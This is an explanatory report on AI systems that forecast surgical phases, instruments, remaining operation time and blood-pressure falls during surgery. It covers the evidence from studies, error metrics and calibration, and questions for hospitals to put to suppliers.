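# Safety of AI forecasts in the operating theatre: reliability, human oversight and assurance

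## What is forecast during an operation, and who acts on it

A theatre forecast is an output that an AI system gives during an operation about something that has not happened yet. It may name the next stage of the operation or the next instrument, estimate how many minutes remain, or warn that the patient's blood pressure is about to fall. Systems may use video from cameras inside the body or on the theatre wall, the current that a device draws, or data from the patient's monitors. Staff often have to act on a forecast before anyone can know whether it is right, and the risk this creates depends on who acts and what they do.

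### Who is in theatre and what they prepare

The surgeon operates, usually with an assistant or a trainee. The scrub nurse stands at the table in a sterile gown and hands over instruments. The circulating nurse works outside the sterile field (the area that only sterile hands and objects may touch) and fetches whatever the others need. The anaesthetist, who in some hospitals works with a nurse anaesthetist, keeps the patient unconscious, still and stable. A coordinator outside the room runs the day's list across several theatres and needs to know when each one will be free.

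Most of these people anticipate what the surgeon will need. Mathenge (2020), in *The importance of the perioperative nurse*, gives examples from an eye surgeon's perspective. Before a retinal operation, the nurse checks that the freezing equipment holds enough liquid nitrogen, although the surgeon may not use it. When a cataract operation goes wrong in a familiar way, the nurse sets up for the repair before anyone asks. Nurses also learn the habits of particular surgeons. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) notes that each scrub nurse anticipates individual surgeons differently, through unspoken cues and a shared understanding of the operation.

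Requests tend to travel down a chain. *Visual mapping of operating theatre team dynamics and communication for reflexive feedback* reports that, in the theatres studied, surgeons asked the scrub nurse for materials, and the scrub nurse passed the request on to a technician or the circulating nurse. The person at the end of the chain therefore has to look furthest ahead. *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* cites a rule of thumb that if the nurse at the table is one step ahead of the surgeon, the circulating nurse must be two steps ahead.

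The anaesthetist has to guess when the operation will finish. Muscle relaxants keep the patient still and give the surgeon room to work, but their effect must be gone by the time the patient wakes and breathes unaided, so the last dose depends on that guess. The coordinator also has to guess the finishing time, and often does so by telephoning the theatre or walking in, which interrupts the team.

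### What working ahead saves

The best-known figure on anticipation comes from *Anticipation, teamwork and cognitive load*, a 2018 study by Sexton, Johnson and colleagues of 12 robot-assisted prostate removals at a cancer centre in Buffalo, New York. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient, and someone at the bedside must take one instrument out of the robot's arm before putting in the next. Two observers timed every request between the surgeon and the team from video and sound recordings. They counted a request as anticipated if someone fulfilled it before the surgeon asked, or without the surgeon asking at all. Anticipated requests took an average of 5 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the rest.

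In an average operation, the team anticipated 37 of 111 requests. Saving 21 seconds on each of the 37 comes to about 13 minutes of the three hours at the console, or 7%, the figure in the paper's results (its abstract has 8%). This assumes that an anticipated request would otherwise have taken the full 26 seconds, which is doubtful because simple, routine requests are probably both quicker to fulfil and easier to foresee. On the same generous assumption, a perfect forecast of the other 74 requests would save at most another 26 minutes. Nobody has tested whether an AI system could save any of that time, since people did all the anticipating in Buffalo.

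Sexton and colleagues found that the larger the share of requests that were anticipated, the higher the workload surgeons reported afterwards (a correlation of 0.74). A later review, *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* (Wong and Crowe, 2024), repeats the figures of 5 and 26 seconds but wrongly states that better anticipation went with a lower mental workload for the surgeon. Sexton and colleagues suspect that complicated operations demand more of everyone, including more anticipation. Twelve operations are too few to establish the cause, but the study does not support the claim that forecasts will reduce the surgeon's workload.

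### Four kinds of forecast

Researchers divide an operation into phases, and phases into smaller steps. Models forecast for the team which phase or step will come next, and sometimes when it will start.

A next-instrument forecast is narrower and easier to act on. *SurgAnt-ViVQA* (2025) describes a research model that answers questions about video of pituitary surgery, the removal of tumours from a gland at the base of the brain. In one published example, the current step had 6.37 minutes left and the surgeon would next need a ring curette, a small looped scraper. Another model predicted 36.6 minutes and a surgical drill. The new model correctly predicted the curette and came within three minutes on the time. That was much closer, but three minutes is still nearly half the time that was left.

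Remaining surgery duration is the estimated time until the operation ends. In *It is Time to Prepare the Next patient*, Guédon, Paalvast and colleagues (2016) estimated it during keyhole gallbladder removals using only the current drawn by the electrosurgical device that surgeons use to free the gallbladder from the liver.

The main physiological forecast is of hypotension, which these studies usually define as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. One warning score for hypotension, the Hypotension Prediction Index, is sold commercially. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* reports a 60-patient randomised trial of a warning system of this type.

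All four kinds face a trade-off that *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes for video. A longer horizon, meaning that the forecast looks further ahead, gives staff more time to act, but the model has to extrapolate from vaguer cues. A forecast with a short horizon may be more specific but come too late to be useful. Lead time is the time staff actually have between the warning and the event.

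Anatomy overlays look similar to forecasts on a screen, but they describe the present. They mark structures or safe areas on the live surgical video. GoNoGoNet, for example, colours the zones where cutting is safe or unsafe during gallbladder surgery. The surgeon can compare an overlay with the tissue at once, but has nothing yet to compare a forecast with. Studies of overlays can therefore show how surgeons respond to AI advice on a screen, but they provide little evidence about whether a prediction about the next ten minutes will be correct.

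### What a wrong forecast costs

Staff act too soon if the forecast time for an event is too early, and are not ready for the event if the forecast time is too late.

| Forecast | Who acts, and how | Cost if it runs early | Cost if it runs late | Can staff undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next phase or step | Circulating nurse fetches equipment from outside | Nurse is away when the team needs something else | Surgeon waits while the nurse fetches it | Mostly: equipment can go back |
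| Next instrument | Circulating nurse opens a sterile pack for the scrub nurse | Pack lies open, and goes to waste if the plan changes | Surgeon waits | No: the contents need sterilising again or go in the bin |
| Remaining surgery duration | Anaesthetist times the last dose of muscle relaxant | Relaxation fades while the surgeon is still working, and the patient may move | Patient is still deeply relaxed when surgery ends | Partly: a further dose restores relaxation, a reversal drug ends it |
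| Remaining surgery duration | Coordinator or nurse anaesthetist sends for the next patient | Patient waits in the holding area | Theatre and team stand idle | Partly: a patient can wait or go back, but idle time is lost |
| Fall in blood pressure | Anaesthetist gives fluid or a drug that raises pressure | Patient gets treatment without needing it, and pressure may overshoot | Pressure falls before treatment starts | Partly: the drug wears off in minutes, fluid stays longer |

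Even fetching equipment carries risk. *The surgical time-out* notes that a circulating nurse who leaves to find an instrument can delay the team and raise the chance of airborne germs reaching the sterile field. A forecast that sends the nurse out for something the surgeon never uses adds that risk without any benefit.

The effect of a late forecast about the muscle relaxant depends on the reversal drug and on whether someone measures the patient's recovery. In *Decurarization After Thoracic Anesthesia using sugammadex compared to neostigmine (DATA trial)*, 36 patients still had a deep or moderate block when surgery ended. Their median time to recover to the usual safety threshold was 420 seconds with neostigmine, the older reversal drug, and 115 seconds with sugammadex. A late forecast may therefore mean a wait of about seven minutes or two, provided that someone measures the recovery. According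 to *A discrete event simulation model of clinical and operating room efficiency outcomes*, staff rarely confirm full recovery before they take out the breathing tube. If the patient has not fully recovered by then, the result can be a blocked airway or low oxygen. Leftover weakness is common even without AI. *Sugammadex versus neostigmine for neuromuscular blockade reversal in outpatient surgeries* reports that it affects up to 40% of patients who receive the usual type of relaxant.

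A forecast with a smaller average error can still be worse for the person who calls the holding area, because a late call is worse than an early one. Guédon and colleagues set the ideal moment for the call at 25 minutes before the last stitch and accepted ten minutes either way. Across 21 live operations, their system's estimates were closer on average than the staff's. But the system tended to run late, whereas the staff tended to call early because they would rather keep one patient waiting than a whole team. When asked at the time, the staff judged 14 of the system's 21 prompts too late.

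### What hospitals use in late 2026

Forecasts of when an operation will finish are in routine use, mainly for managing the day's operating list. Houston Methodist, a hospital group in Texas, has wall or ceiling cameras from the company Apella in its theatres, and a live board shows each case's progress and predicted duration. The group's own account, *Ambient Intelligence*, says the system went groupwide in early 2024 and can detect when a case is likely to overrun. By January 2026 it covered more than 200 operating rooms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Houston Methodist joins $80M investment in ambient AI startup*. Tampa General Hospital says the same company's product predicts case and turnover durations.

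The evidence of benefit is encouraging but rather thin. *Implementation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Is Associated with Increased Case Volume* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 heart and chest theatres at Houston Methodist with a weighted mix of the group's other sites, and found about 25 more cases a month, a rise of 7%. The hospital's publicity gives 15% for its pilot. Managers also reviewed cleaning, anaesthesia timing and turnover between cases, so the 7% rise cannot be attributed to the AI alone. A check that treated each comparison site in turn as if it had the system did not reach statistical significance. An Apella employee ran the original analysis and a hospital analyst repeated it, but the hospital is an investor in Apella. The study counted completed cases and did not test whether the predicted durations were right, so it does not show whether an anaesthetist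 should trust them.

Blood-pressure warnings are also on the market and have been tested in randomised trials. Live surgical AI overlays are in clinical research. In August 2026, The National reported on a London pituitary operation in which a system recognised anatomy and instruments as the surgeon worked.

Models that forecast the next step or instrument from surgical video are still research code. Mascagni and colleagues found in June 2026 that work on anticipation from such video had only been tested retrospectively, on curated recordings. That includes RSDNet, which estimates the remaining duration of surgery from keyhole video. The systems that have reached live theatres use simpler methods, based on room cameras or the electrical current of a single device.

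### Writing down the intended use

A forecast of "twenty-five minutes left" helps a coordinator to plan the list. If an anaesthetist uses the same forecast to decide on a last dose, it becomes clinical decision support, the term for software that gives clinicians information or advice for decisions about a patient.

In both cases there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must decide before the output has any effect on the patient. A robot that passed instruments based on its own forecast, with nobody approving the handover, would have no human in the loop. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that the output is checked, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, an anaesthetist might skip a dose because the screen shows ten minutes remaining, even though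 the surgeon is plainly struggling, or overlook a falling blood pressure because no alarm has sounded.

An intended-use statement fixes in advance who may do what with the output. Mascagni and colleagues note that medical software needs one, and that hospitals do not always use a product as its documents describe. "Supports theatre efficiency by predicting surgical progress" would permit almost anything. A usable statement names the user, the output, the permitted action and the excluded cases. For a system like the one in the gallbladder study it might read:

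> During a planned keyhole gallbladder removal, the system shows a prompt that about 25 minutes remain to the theatre coordinator and the nurse anaesthetist who phones the holding area. The nurse anaesthetist may then decide to have the next patient prepared. Nobody may use the prompt to time drugs or to hurry the surgeon. It does not apply to operations likely to take less than 40 minutes, emergencies, operations that change to open surgery, or operations by surgeons whose cases were not part of the testing.

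Two of the exclusions follow directly from the results. The system of Guédon and colleagues gathered data for 15 minutes before its first prediction, and it performed well only in operations longer than 40 minutes. The training and test cases came from the same three surgeons, and surgeons differ in how early they switch the device on. The other two exclusions are precautions for situations in which surgeons may not follow the usual pattern of device use.

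The most important restriction is the ban on using the forecast to time drugs. An error of ten minutes either way is tolerable for a phone call. To time drugs, an anaesthetist would need to know how often an operation ends ten minutes sooner than forecast, and in how many of those cases the patient would still be deeply relaxed. Neither was measured in the 21 gallbladder operations.

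## How timing forecasts are made and how to read their accuracy

Software now recognises the current phase of an operation much better than it predicts when the next one will begin. *SurgPhase* (Meng, Cook and colleagues, 2026) identified the current phase with 90% accuracy in recordings of pituitary surgery. The model in *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (2026) used video of keyhole surgery to predict which way the camera would move, and just before the movement it was right 95% of the time. Models that predict times are less accurate. When the next phase of a gallbladder removal is less than three minutes away, a leading research model's estimate of when it will start is wrong by 46 seconds on average. The model's estimate of when the operation will finish is wrong by about eight minutes, in operations that typically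 last 38 minutes.

### From video to forecast

A surgical camera records about 25 frames a second. Most research systems keep one frame a second and shrink it to a small square image, which still leaves 3,600 frames for an hour of surgery.

An image network then converts each frame into a list of numbers, called features, that describes what is in view. *SWAG* (Boels, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses 768 numbers per frame. Researchers usually start with a network trained on everyday photographs and train it further on surgical images. In *RSDNet* (Twinanda, Yengera and colleagues, 2018), leaving out this further training raised the average error in the predicted finishing time of gallbladder removals from 8.1 to 12.3 minutes, which was worse than assuming that every operation lasts the usual time.

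*Adaptive Graph Learning from Spatial Information for Surgical Workflow Anticipation* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes software that draws a box around each instrument and around the tissue under operation. It passes on only each box's position, size and confidence score. For each frame, a further network (the adaptive graph) picks the combinations of instruments and tissue that seem to be interacting. Blur has little effect on the boxes, but they leave out detail such as tissue texture.

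One frame rarely shows how far an operation has got, since the same grasper may hold the same gallbladder at minute 10 and at minute 30. A second network therefore processes the features in order and keeps a summary of the operation so far. RSDNet uses a long short-term memory network, which updates a running memory at every frame. SWAG uses a transformer, which compares moments from the previous 24 minutes with one another. During a live operation the network has only the frames up to the present, so a test on recordings is fair only if the researchers withheld later frames.

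The last layer turns the summary into a forecast. This may be a single number, such as the minutes until the surgeon needs the scissors or finishes the operation, or a sequence. SWAG, for example, predicts which phase will be under way one minute from now, two minutes from now, and so on. Training requires the right answer for every frame of past operations. Finishing times don't have to be labelled by hand, because the length of a recording shows how much time was left at each point, but someone has to mark where each phase begins and ends.

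Many forecasting models also identify the current phase or step, and a mistake there can make the forecast wrong. The recognised phase can flicker during live use because successive frames look alike, according to *Shifted Window Temporal Transformer for YOLO-Guided Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Surgery* (2026). *TTDF* (2026) describes a filter for this problem. It first discards phase changes that come from jitter or break the normal order of the operation, then checks the rest against the image. A filter that waits for the same result across several frames makes the display steadier but slower to update, and one that enforces the normal order could suppress a real departure from it, such as a return to an earlier step to stop bleeding.

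*PitRSDNet* (Wijekoon, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows how errors in identifying surgical steps can carry over into forecasts of when a pituitary operation will finish. The researchers fed the model's own record of earlier steps back into it. With 33 recordings, this raised the error in the last ten minutes from 7.87 to 11.15 minutes, probably because the model had misidentified too many steps. With 88 recordings, the error fell slightly, from 4.33 to 4.08 minutes. The test sets held only eight and ten operations, so the exact figures mean little.

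### The horizon and the target

For the next phase or instrument, researchers usually set a horizon of two, three or five minutes and ignore exact timing beyond it. The target, meaning the number that the model should output, is the smaller of the horizon and the time to the next event:

target = min(horizon, time until the event)

Suppose the surgeon will pick up the scissors at minute 14 and the horizon is three minutes. The target stays at 3 until minute 11, then counts down to 0 at minute 14. An output of 3 therefore means "not within three minutes". This cap suits a scrub nurse, who gains little from knowing whether an instrument will be needed in 22 minutes or 25. But it also makes most targets identical, which distorts the average error.

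### Why a single average misleads

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the mean absolute error. They take the gap between the predicted and true times at each frame, ignoring whether the prediction was early or late, and average the gaps across frames.

A supplier could truthfully advertise an average error of nine seconds for a product that never gives a warning. For example, an instrument might be due within a three-minute horizon in 10% of frames. A model that always predicts "not within three minutes" outputs 3 every time. In 90% of frames this matches the target, so the error is zero. In the other 10%, the true time runs evenly from three minutes down to zero, so the error averages 1.5 minutes. The average over all frames is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 minutes, or nine seconds.

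Researchers therefore report the error inside the horizon and the error outside it separately, and often give the plain average of the two as a "weighted" error. Some also report the error for events that are almost due, in the last tenth of the horizon. The table compares the useless model with the instrument forecasts of Zhang and colleagues at a three-minute horizon. The useless model's figures and the last row for both models come from the same arithmetic as above.

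| Average error in minutes | Always "not within three minutes" | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument due within three minutes | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| Instrument not due within three minutes | 0 | 0.19 |
| Weighted error (average of the two) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Instrument due within 18 seconds | 2.85 | 1.21 |
| All frames, if 10% are within the horizon | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The useless model has a lower unweighted average error over all frames than the real one, but its weighted error is modestly higher. TimeLSTM, an older method in the same comparison, had a weighted error of 0.76, no better than never giving a warning.

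The error for the last 18 seconds matters most to the person holding the instruments. It is 1.21 minutes, up from 0.96, although a forecast would be expected to improve as the event approaches. With so little time left, an error that large must come from predicting the request too late. On average, the countdown would still show more than a minute when the surgeon was about to ask. The model probably misses some requests altogether and is still predicting "not within three minutes" when they come.

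### The next phase and the next instrument

Zhang and colleagues and Boels and colleagues both tested their phase forecasts on Cholec80, a public set of 80 recordings of gallbladder removals, with 60 for training and 20 for testing. At a three-minute horizon the results are almost the same, with a weighted error of 0.47 minutes for the adaptive graph and 0.48 for SWAG, and an error of 0.77 minutes for both when the phase is due within the horizon. At two minutes SWAG is slightly ahead, with a weighted error of 0.32 against 0.35. At five minutes an older method, IIA-Net, beats both, but it needs people to outline instruments by hand in the training images.

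SWAG's forecasts of a whole sequence of phases are much weaker. Boels and colleagues score them with F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and is high only when both precision (the share of predictions that were right) and recall (the share of real events that the model predicted) are high. Over the next 20 minutes of a gallbladder removal, the main version of SWAG scored 32.1%, and none of the four versions beat a look-up table that scored 39.5%. Given the current phase, the table used how often each phase had been under way a given number of minutes later in the training operations.

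For hysterectomies, which follow a less regular course, SWAG did better than the table, scoring 41.3% over 30 minutes against the table's 34.3%. The table's predictions also jumped between phases from one minute to the next, so a nurse could hardly have used them as a plan. But the table's better score on gallbladder operations shows why a complicated model should be tested alongside a simple one. Most of the methods scored below 30% for predictions more than 15 to 20 minutes ahead.

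Wagner, Jourdan and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments*, worked with a much shorter horizon. Their robot arm picks up the next instrument for a gallbladder removal before the surgeon asks. They trained its software on recordings from one Munich hospital and tested it on recordings of eight other operations there. The paper states that the system can anticipate 71.54% of the instruments required, but that figure is an F1 score. The closest measure of that share is the recall, 70.31%. A prediction counted as timely if it came between six seconds before and one second after the previous instrument left the camera's view. That may be enough for a robot with the instrument beside it, but a circulating nurse could not fetch and open a sterile pack in six seconds.

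Accuracy also varies widely between instruments, which the average does not show. An operation had about 24 instrument changes, 20 of them through the surgeon's right-hand port (the tube through which instruments enter the abdomen). On the left, where changes are few and follow the phases, the scores for the grasper and the irrigator exceeded 95%. On the right, the clip applier scored 76%, the scissors 34% and the irrigator 17%. Surgeons need the irrigator on that side when there is bleeding or too much smoke, which happened only three times in the eight operations. A system that learns from routine events has little data for predicting what surgeons will need when something goes wrong, which is when a delay may do the most harm.

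### The finishing time

Later systems for predicting the end of an operation from video followed RSDNet's approach. Twinanda and colleagues used recordings of 120 gallbladder removals and 170 gastric bypasses, and compared RSDNet with a simple rule that subtracts the time already elapsed from the median length of past operations. RSDNet's average error was 8.1 minutes for gallbladder removals, against 10.7 for the rule, and 15.6 minutes for bypasses, against 21.3. For the middle half of operations by length, however, the rule was better by one minute for gallbladder removals and about two for bypasses. RSDNet was more accurate for short and long operations, which are the ones that disrupt the day's schedule.

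RSDNet's error shrank over the course of bypass operations, from 21.9 minutes in the first quarter of the operation to 10.9 in the last. In the last quarter, it overestimated the remaining time at 78% of the points tested, by about 12 minutes on average. Twinanda and colleagues conclude that when the model shows little time left, staff can expect the operation to end within that time. But the same bias makes the predicted end time too late, which is the worse error for whoever calls the next patient.

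Errors near the end of an operation need careful interpretation. In long bypass operations, the simple rule was already at zero with 25 minutes still to go. From then on its error equalled the time left, so it shrank steadily and was smaller than RSDNet's in the last ten minutes. Any display stuck at zero has an average error of 2.5 minutes over the last five minutes of an operation and 5 minutes over the last ten. The table compares published results with these averages.

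| System and operation | Recordings | Error over whole operation (min) | Error near the end (min) | Display stuck at zero (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSDNet, gallbladder | 80 | 10.01 | 8.36 (last 5) | 2.5 |
| SWAG, gallbladder | 80 | 8.18 | 2.24 (last 5) | 2.5 |
| PitRSDNet, pituitary | 88 | 12.25 | 4.08 (last 10) | 5 |
| PitRSDNet, pituitary | 88 | 12.25 | 6.20 (last 20) | 10 |
| Adaptive graph, cataract | 101 | 0.99 | 0.58 (last 5) | 2.5 |

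The RSDNet figures here come from a later comparison that Boels and colleagues reproduce. They are worse than the 8.1 minutes reported in the original paper, which used a larger set of recordings, so the error reported for a single system can differ between evaluations. SWAG barely improves on a stuck display in the last five minutes. The cataract forecasts clearly improve on one, although those operations last only 2 to 20 minutes.

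It is more useful to group the errors by the predicted time left, because staff can see that prediction on the screen during the operation but learn the actual time left only when it ends. Twinanda and colleagues grouped errors this way for predictions of 5 to 30 minutes.

Wijekoon and colleagues set clinical targets for PitRSDNet of an error below 5 minutes in the last 10 to 20 minutes of an operation, when anaesthetists would use the forecast, and below 10 minutes over the whole operation. They consider the first target met. The full model met it for the last 10 minutes but not for the last 20, where a simpler version had an error of 4.98 minutes. No version met the target for the whole operation. A method that predicts timing without a neural network, by averaging the lengths of the three past operations with the most similar order of steps, had an error of 5.75 minutes in the last 10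 minutes.

The largest studies of live forecasts of finishing times do not use video. *Continuous real-time prediction of surgical case duration* (Jiao, Xue and colleagues, 2022) used the anaesthetic records of 70,826 operations at eight hospitals. Its model combines facts known beforehand, such as the name of the procedure, with the drugs and vital signs recorded during the operation. The model gives probabilities for a range of durations, so the study measured its accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares all of these probabilities with the actual duration. For a forecast of a single number, the score equals the absolute error in minutes. The average score was 13.8 minutes, 6.4 minutes better than that of an established statistical method. An hour ahead, the model predicted whether theatres would run past 15:00, a common end of shift, with 89% accuracy, compared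 with 78% for the schedule. These percentages do not show how many of the errors were missed overruns and how many were false alarms.

*Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* (Jiao and Kannampallil, 2024) describes a later silent trial of a version of the model, in which it made predictions on live cases but staff did not see them. Over ten months and 62,142 procedures at four hospitals, the model's average score was 27.19 minutes, compared with 51.66 for the scheduled duration after correction for its usual bias. Much of the difference between the model's score and the earlier one, which was about half as large, probably comes from how the two studies calculated their averages. The first study weighted every operation equally, whereas the second weighted every prediction equally. Because the model made a prediction every minute,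 a five-hour operation counted ten times as much as a half-hour one.

The model improves most on the schedule when an operation is nearly over. Jiao and Kannampallil attribute this to signs in the record such as the return of the patient's own breathing, anti-sickness drugs and drugs that reverse muscle relaxation. These signs help a coordinator outside the room, but an anaesthetist deciding when to reverse the relaxant gains nothing from a forecast that becomes more accurate once the reversal drug is in the record. The model predicts the end of the anaesthetic, which comes after the last stitch.

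### What to ask a supplier for

The supplier should state the horizon and say whether the average gives equal weight to operations or to predictions. A buyer should also ask for the following:

- The error for each phase and each instrument, inside the horizon and just before the event. Zhang and colleagues found their model weaker at anticipating the clip applier, which seals the duct and artery before the surgeon cuts them. They suspect that their boxes do not capture those structures well enough.

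- The error for each surgeon and each hospital, including hospitals that supplied no training data. PitRSDNet learned from two consultants at one London hospital. The Munich robot predicts the surgical drain fairly well, but that hospital uses a drain as standard and others do not. *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration* (2025) notes that researchers rarely test models of operation length on outside data. Its own method was to leave out one hospital and year at a time, train on the rest and test on the part left out. Jiao and Kannampallil did report results by hospital, but could not use the surgeon's identity because their live data feed did not include it.

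- Results for the longest and most unusual operations. In the first quarter of long bypasses, RSDNet predicted about 38 minutes too little. For one unusually short pituitary operation, the best of the models that Wijekoon and colleagues compared was wrong by 40.6 minutes on average. In cataract surgery, the adaptive graph's error was 1.17 minutes for eight eyes with marked inflammation or scarring and 0.88 for twelve without. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of reliability, although the error is a third larger.

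- A comparison with a good estimate made before the operation. Beating the schedule may only show that the schedule was poor. In *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model*, a model that used only information available the day before had an average error of 39.6 minutes, against 51.8 for the one built into the hospital's records system. About 22% of the operations had no historical average to draw on. An editorial on the 70,826-case study, *Case duration prediction and estimating time remaining in ongoing cases* (2022), says that most cases have little or no history for the scheduled procedure.

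- A comparison with the staff's own estimates, on the same operations. In the gallbladder study by Guédon and colleagues, the system's average error was 14 minutes and the staff's was 19. In operations longer than 40 minutes the gap was wider, at 9 minutes against 29. But the staff made no estimate when there was no next patient to prepare, so the two averages cover different sets of operations. The measure also counts the staff's deliberately early calls as errors.

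- The delay between an event in theatre and the updated forecast. In the silent trial, about three minutes passed between an entry in the patient's record and its use in a prediction, on top of any time that staff took to make the entry. That hardly matters for a call 25 minutes before the end, but it would use up the whole of a three-minute horizon. Video avoids the wait for someone to type, although large models can still be slow. Meng and colleagues rejected transformers for their online service because they took too long and needed too much memory. The supplier should measure the delay on the equipment that the hospital will use, from the camera to the screen.

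## Confident but wrong: checking a forecast's stated certainty

Average errors describe a model's record over many operations. Staff in theatre see one forecast in one operation, and they cannot tell from "40 minutes" whether the surgeon might finish in 20. Some models therefore attach a range or a probability to each forecast, which helps only if the stated certainty is right. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its forecasts turn out right. About 90% of the forecasts a model makes with 90% confidence should come true. For forecasts with a range, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of real outcomes that fall inside the range.

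### What false precision costs

Suppose a model predicts that an operation has 40 minutes left, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 5 minutes. If the errors follow a bell curve, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations, so the model's 90% range extends 8.2 minutes either side of 40, from about 32 to 48 minutes. Now suppose the forecast is right on average but the true standard deviation is 15 minutes. The same range then extends only 8.2 ÷ 15 = 0.55 standard deviations either side, and about 42% of operations end within it instead of 90%.

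The error also changes when the next patient should arrive. Suppose a minute of idle theatre costs four times as much as a minute of patient waiting, and ignore the time for cleaning. Moving the arrival one minute later saves a minute of waiting if the operation is still running, and adds a minute of idle theatre if it has ended. The two balance when

4 × chance that the operation has ended = 1 × chance that it is still running

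This holds when the chance that it has ended is 20%, so the patient should arrive at the 20th percentile of the finishing time. If the finishing time follows a bell curve, that is 0.84 standard deviations before the average.

| | By the model (standard deviation 5) | In truth (standard deviation 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 32 to 48 minutes | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Operations that end between 32 and 48 minutes | 90% | 42% |
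| Operations that end more than 10 minutes early | 2% | 25% |
| Best arrival time for the next patient | 36 minutes | 27 minutes |

If the coordinator follows the model, the next patient arrives at minute 36. The theatre stands idle after 39% of operations instead of 20%, and the average idle time rises from 1.7 to 4.1 minutes, but the average wait falls from 14 minutes to 8, so the total cost is only 18% above the best possible. An anaesthetist who used the same forecast to time a muscle relaxant would run a much larger risk. The model's figures imply that one operation in 44 ends more than ten minutes early, but one in four actually does.

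*Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression* (Ng, Gabriel and colleagues, 2017) applies the same logic to booking theatres, using a fixed percentile of each operation's predicted distribution. The bell curve is a simplification, because all of the 30 most common procedures in the study's records had a long tail of slow cases. A hospital should therefore take its percentile from real durations where it can.

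### How a precise but wrong time arises

In the first minutes, most operations of the same type look alike, so a model with no sign that an operation will be short or long tends to predict a duration close to the average in its training data. The 88 pituitary operations that Wijekoon and colleagues used had a median length of 64 minutes, but a few took less than 40 or more than 125. A model that predicts the average starts its countdown at nearly the same number in every operation and lowers it by one minute each minute. The countdown looks precise because it is so smooth. The error can also persist. On the recordings where SWAG did worst, Boels and colleagues found that it consistently predicted phases that were too long or too short.

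An average is also a poor forecast when an operation can go one of two ways. Six of the 14 steps in the pituitary recordings are optional. Suppose an optional step takes 20 minutes and surgeons perform it in half of cases, so either 30 or 50 minutes remain. A model trained to keep its errors small will tend to predict about 40, which is wrong either way. The display then jumps by about ten minutes once the surgeon's choice becomes visible. A countdown to when an instrument will be needed may instead get stuck. If the surgeon will need the scissors either in one minute or not within the three-minute horizon, the display may stay near the midpoint of two minutes.

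Bleeding or a change of plan breaks the usual order of an operation. In pituitary surgery, the surgeon may have to stop to control bleeding at any stage. The countdown may keep falling while the operation makes no progress, or the display may show an impossible order, such as closing followed by more dissection. Baxter and Jannin (2026), in *Hallucinations and constraints*, propose that regulators count such violations separately from ordinary errors, since they are easy to define and measure. They wrote 20 rules for robot-assisted hysterectomy, most of them about the order of phases, and built them into the last layer of a network so that its output could not break them. In simulated operations, this removed every ordering error and raised the share of correctly labelled moments from 55% to 63%. More than a third of the moments were still labelled wrongly, though, and an impossible order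 could no longer reveal these errors. The simulation also followed the same rules as the network, so the network was never tested on an operation that departed from them.

When smoke hides the field or the surgeon withdraws the camera to clean it, models that keep a running memory can continue the countdown as if the operation were proceeding normally. The training labels may encourage this, because in 55 of the 88 pituitary recordings Wijekoon and colleagues counted any time outside the patient as part of the previous step. When Zhang and colleagues blurred their recordings, their box-based model kept its forecast of scissors, but the forecast from a model that used only the images faded. On a display, a faded forecast would look the same as a genuine "not within three minutes".

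A model's confidence does not always fall when the image gets worse. Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, tested this on software that outlines instruments in video of robotic surgery. They degraded the images with blur, noise, compression and changes in brightness and contrast, but did not test smoke. They then scored how well the software's uncertainty separated wrong outlines from right ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Uncertainty scored 0.48. A separate monitor that also checked the outline's shape, its movement between frames and the image quality scored 0.81, even on types of damage that were absent from its training. But with moderate damage, the monitor raised false alarms on up to 40% of the frames with correct outlines. For another outlining model, SAM2, uncertainty alone scored at least 0.98 and beat the monitor. These models outline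 what is in the current frame and do not make forecasts, but a forecast that relied on their outlines would inherit the errors.

The hospital's cases may also differ from those the model was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. *CPKD* (2025) describes a model that recognises the phases of an endoscopic operation to remove early tumours from the lining of the gut. The model did worse on 95 recordings from two other centres, which the paper attributes to different tools and levels of experience. In *Towards Robust Algorithms for Surgical Phase Recognition via Digital Twin Representation* (2024), a phase model that did well on the Cholec80 gallbladder recordings did poorly on two other sets of recordings of the same operation. In the robotic set, it failed to identify the clipping and cutting phases. A display with this problem may look normal in any single operation, but the same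 errors recur from case to case, such as a countdown that always runs late or a phase that never appears.

### Uncertainty about the future and gaps in the training data

A finishing time may be uncertain because the surgeon has not yet made a decision or the anatomy is not yet visible. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, usually because its training data included few similar cases, and more data would reduce it. *Meta-SurDiff* (2025) makes a related distinction for phase recognition, between unclear frames and phases that are rare in the training data.

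Staff should respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. If the operation could go either way, a wide range is the correct forecast and staff can prepare for both outcomes. If the case is unlike those in the training data, staff should disregard the forecast.

A system can separate the two by running several networks, each of which predicts a time and a standard deviation. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the two sources add up:

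total variance = average of the networks' own variances + variance between their predicted times

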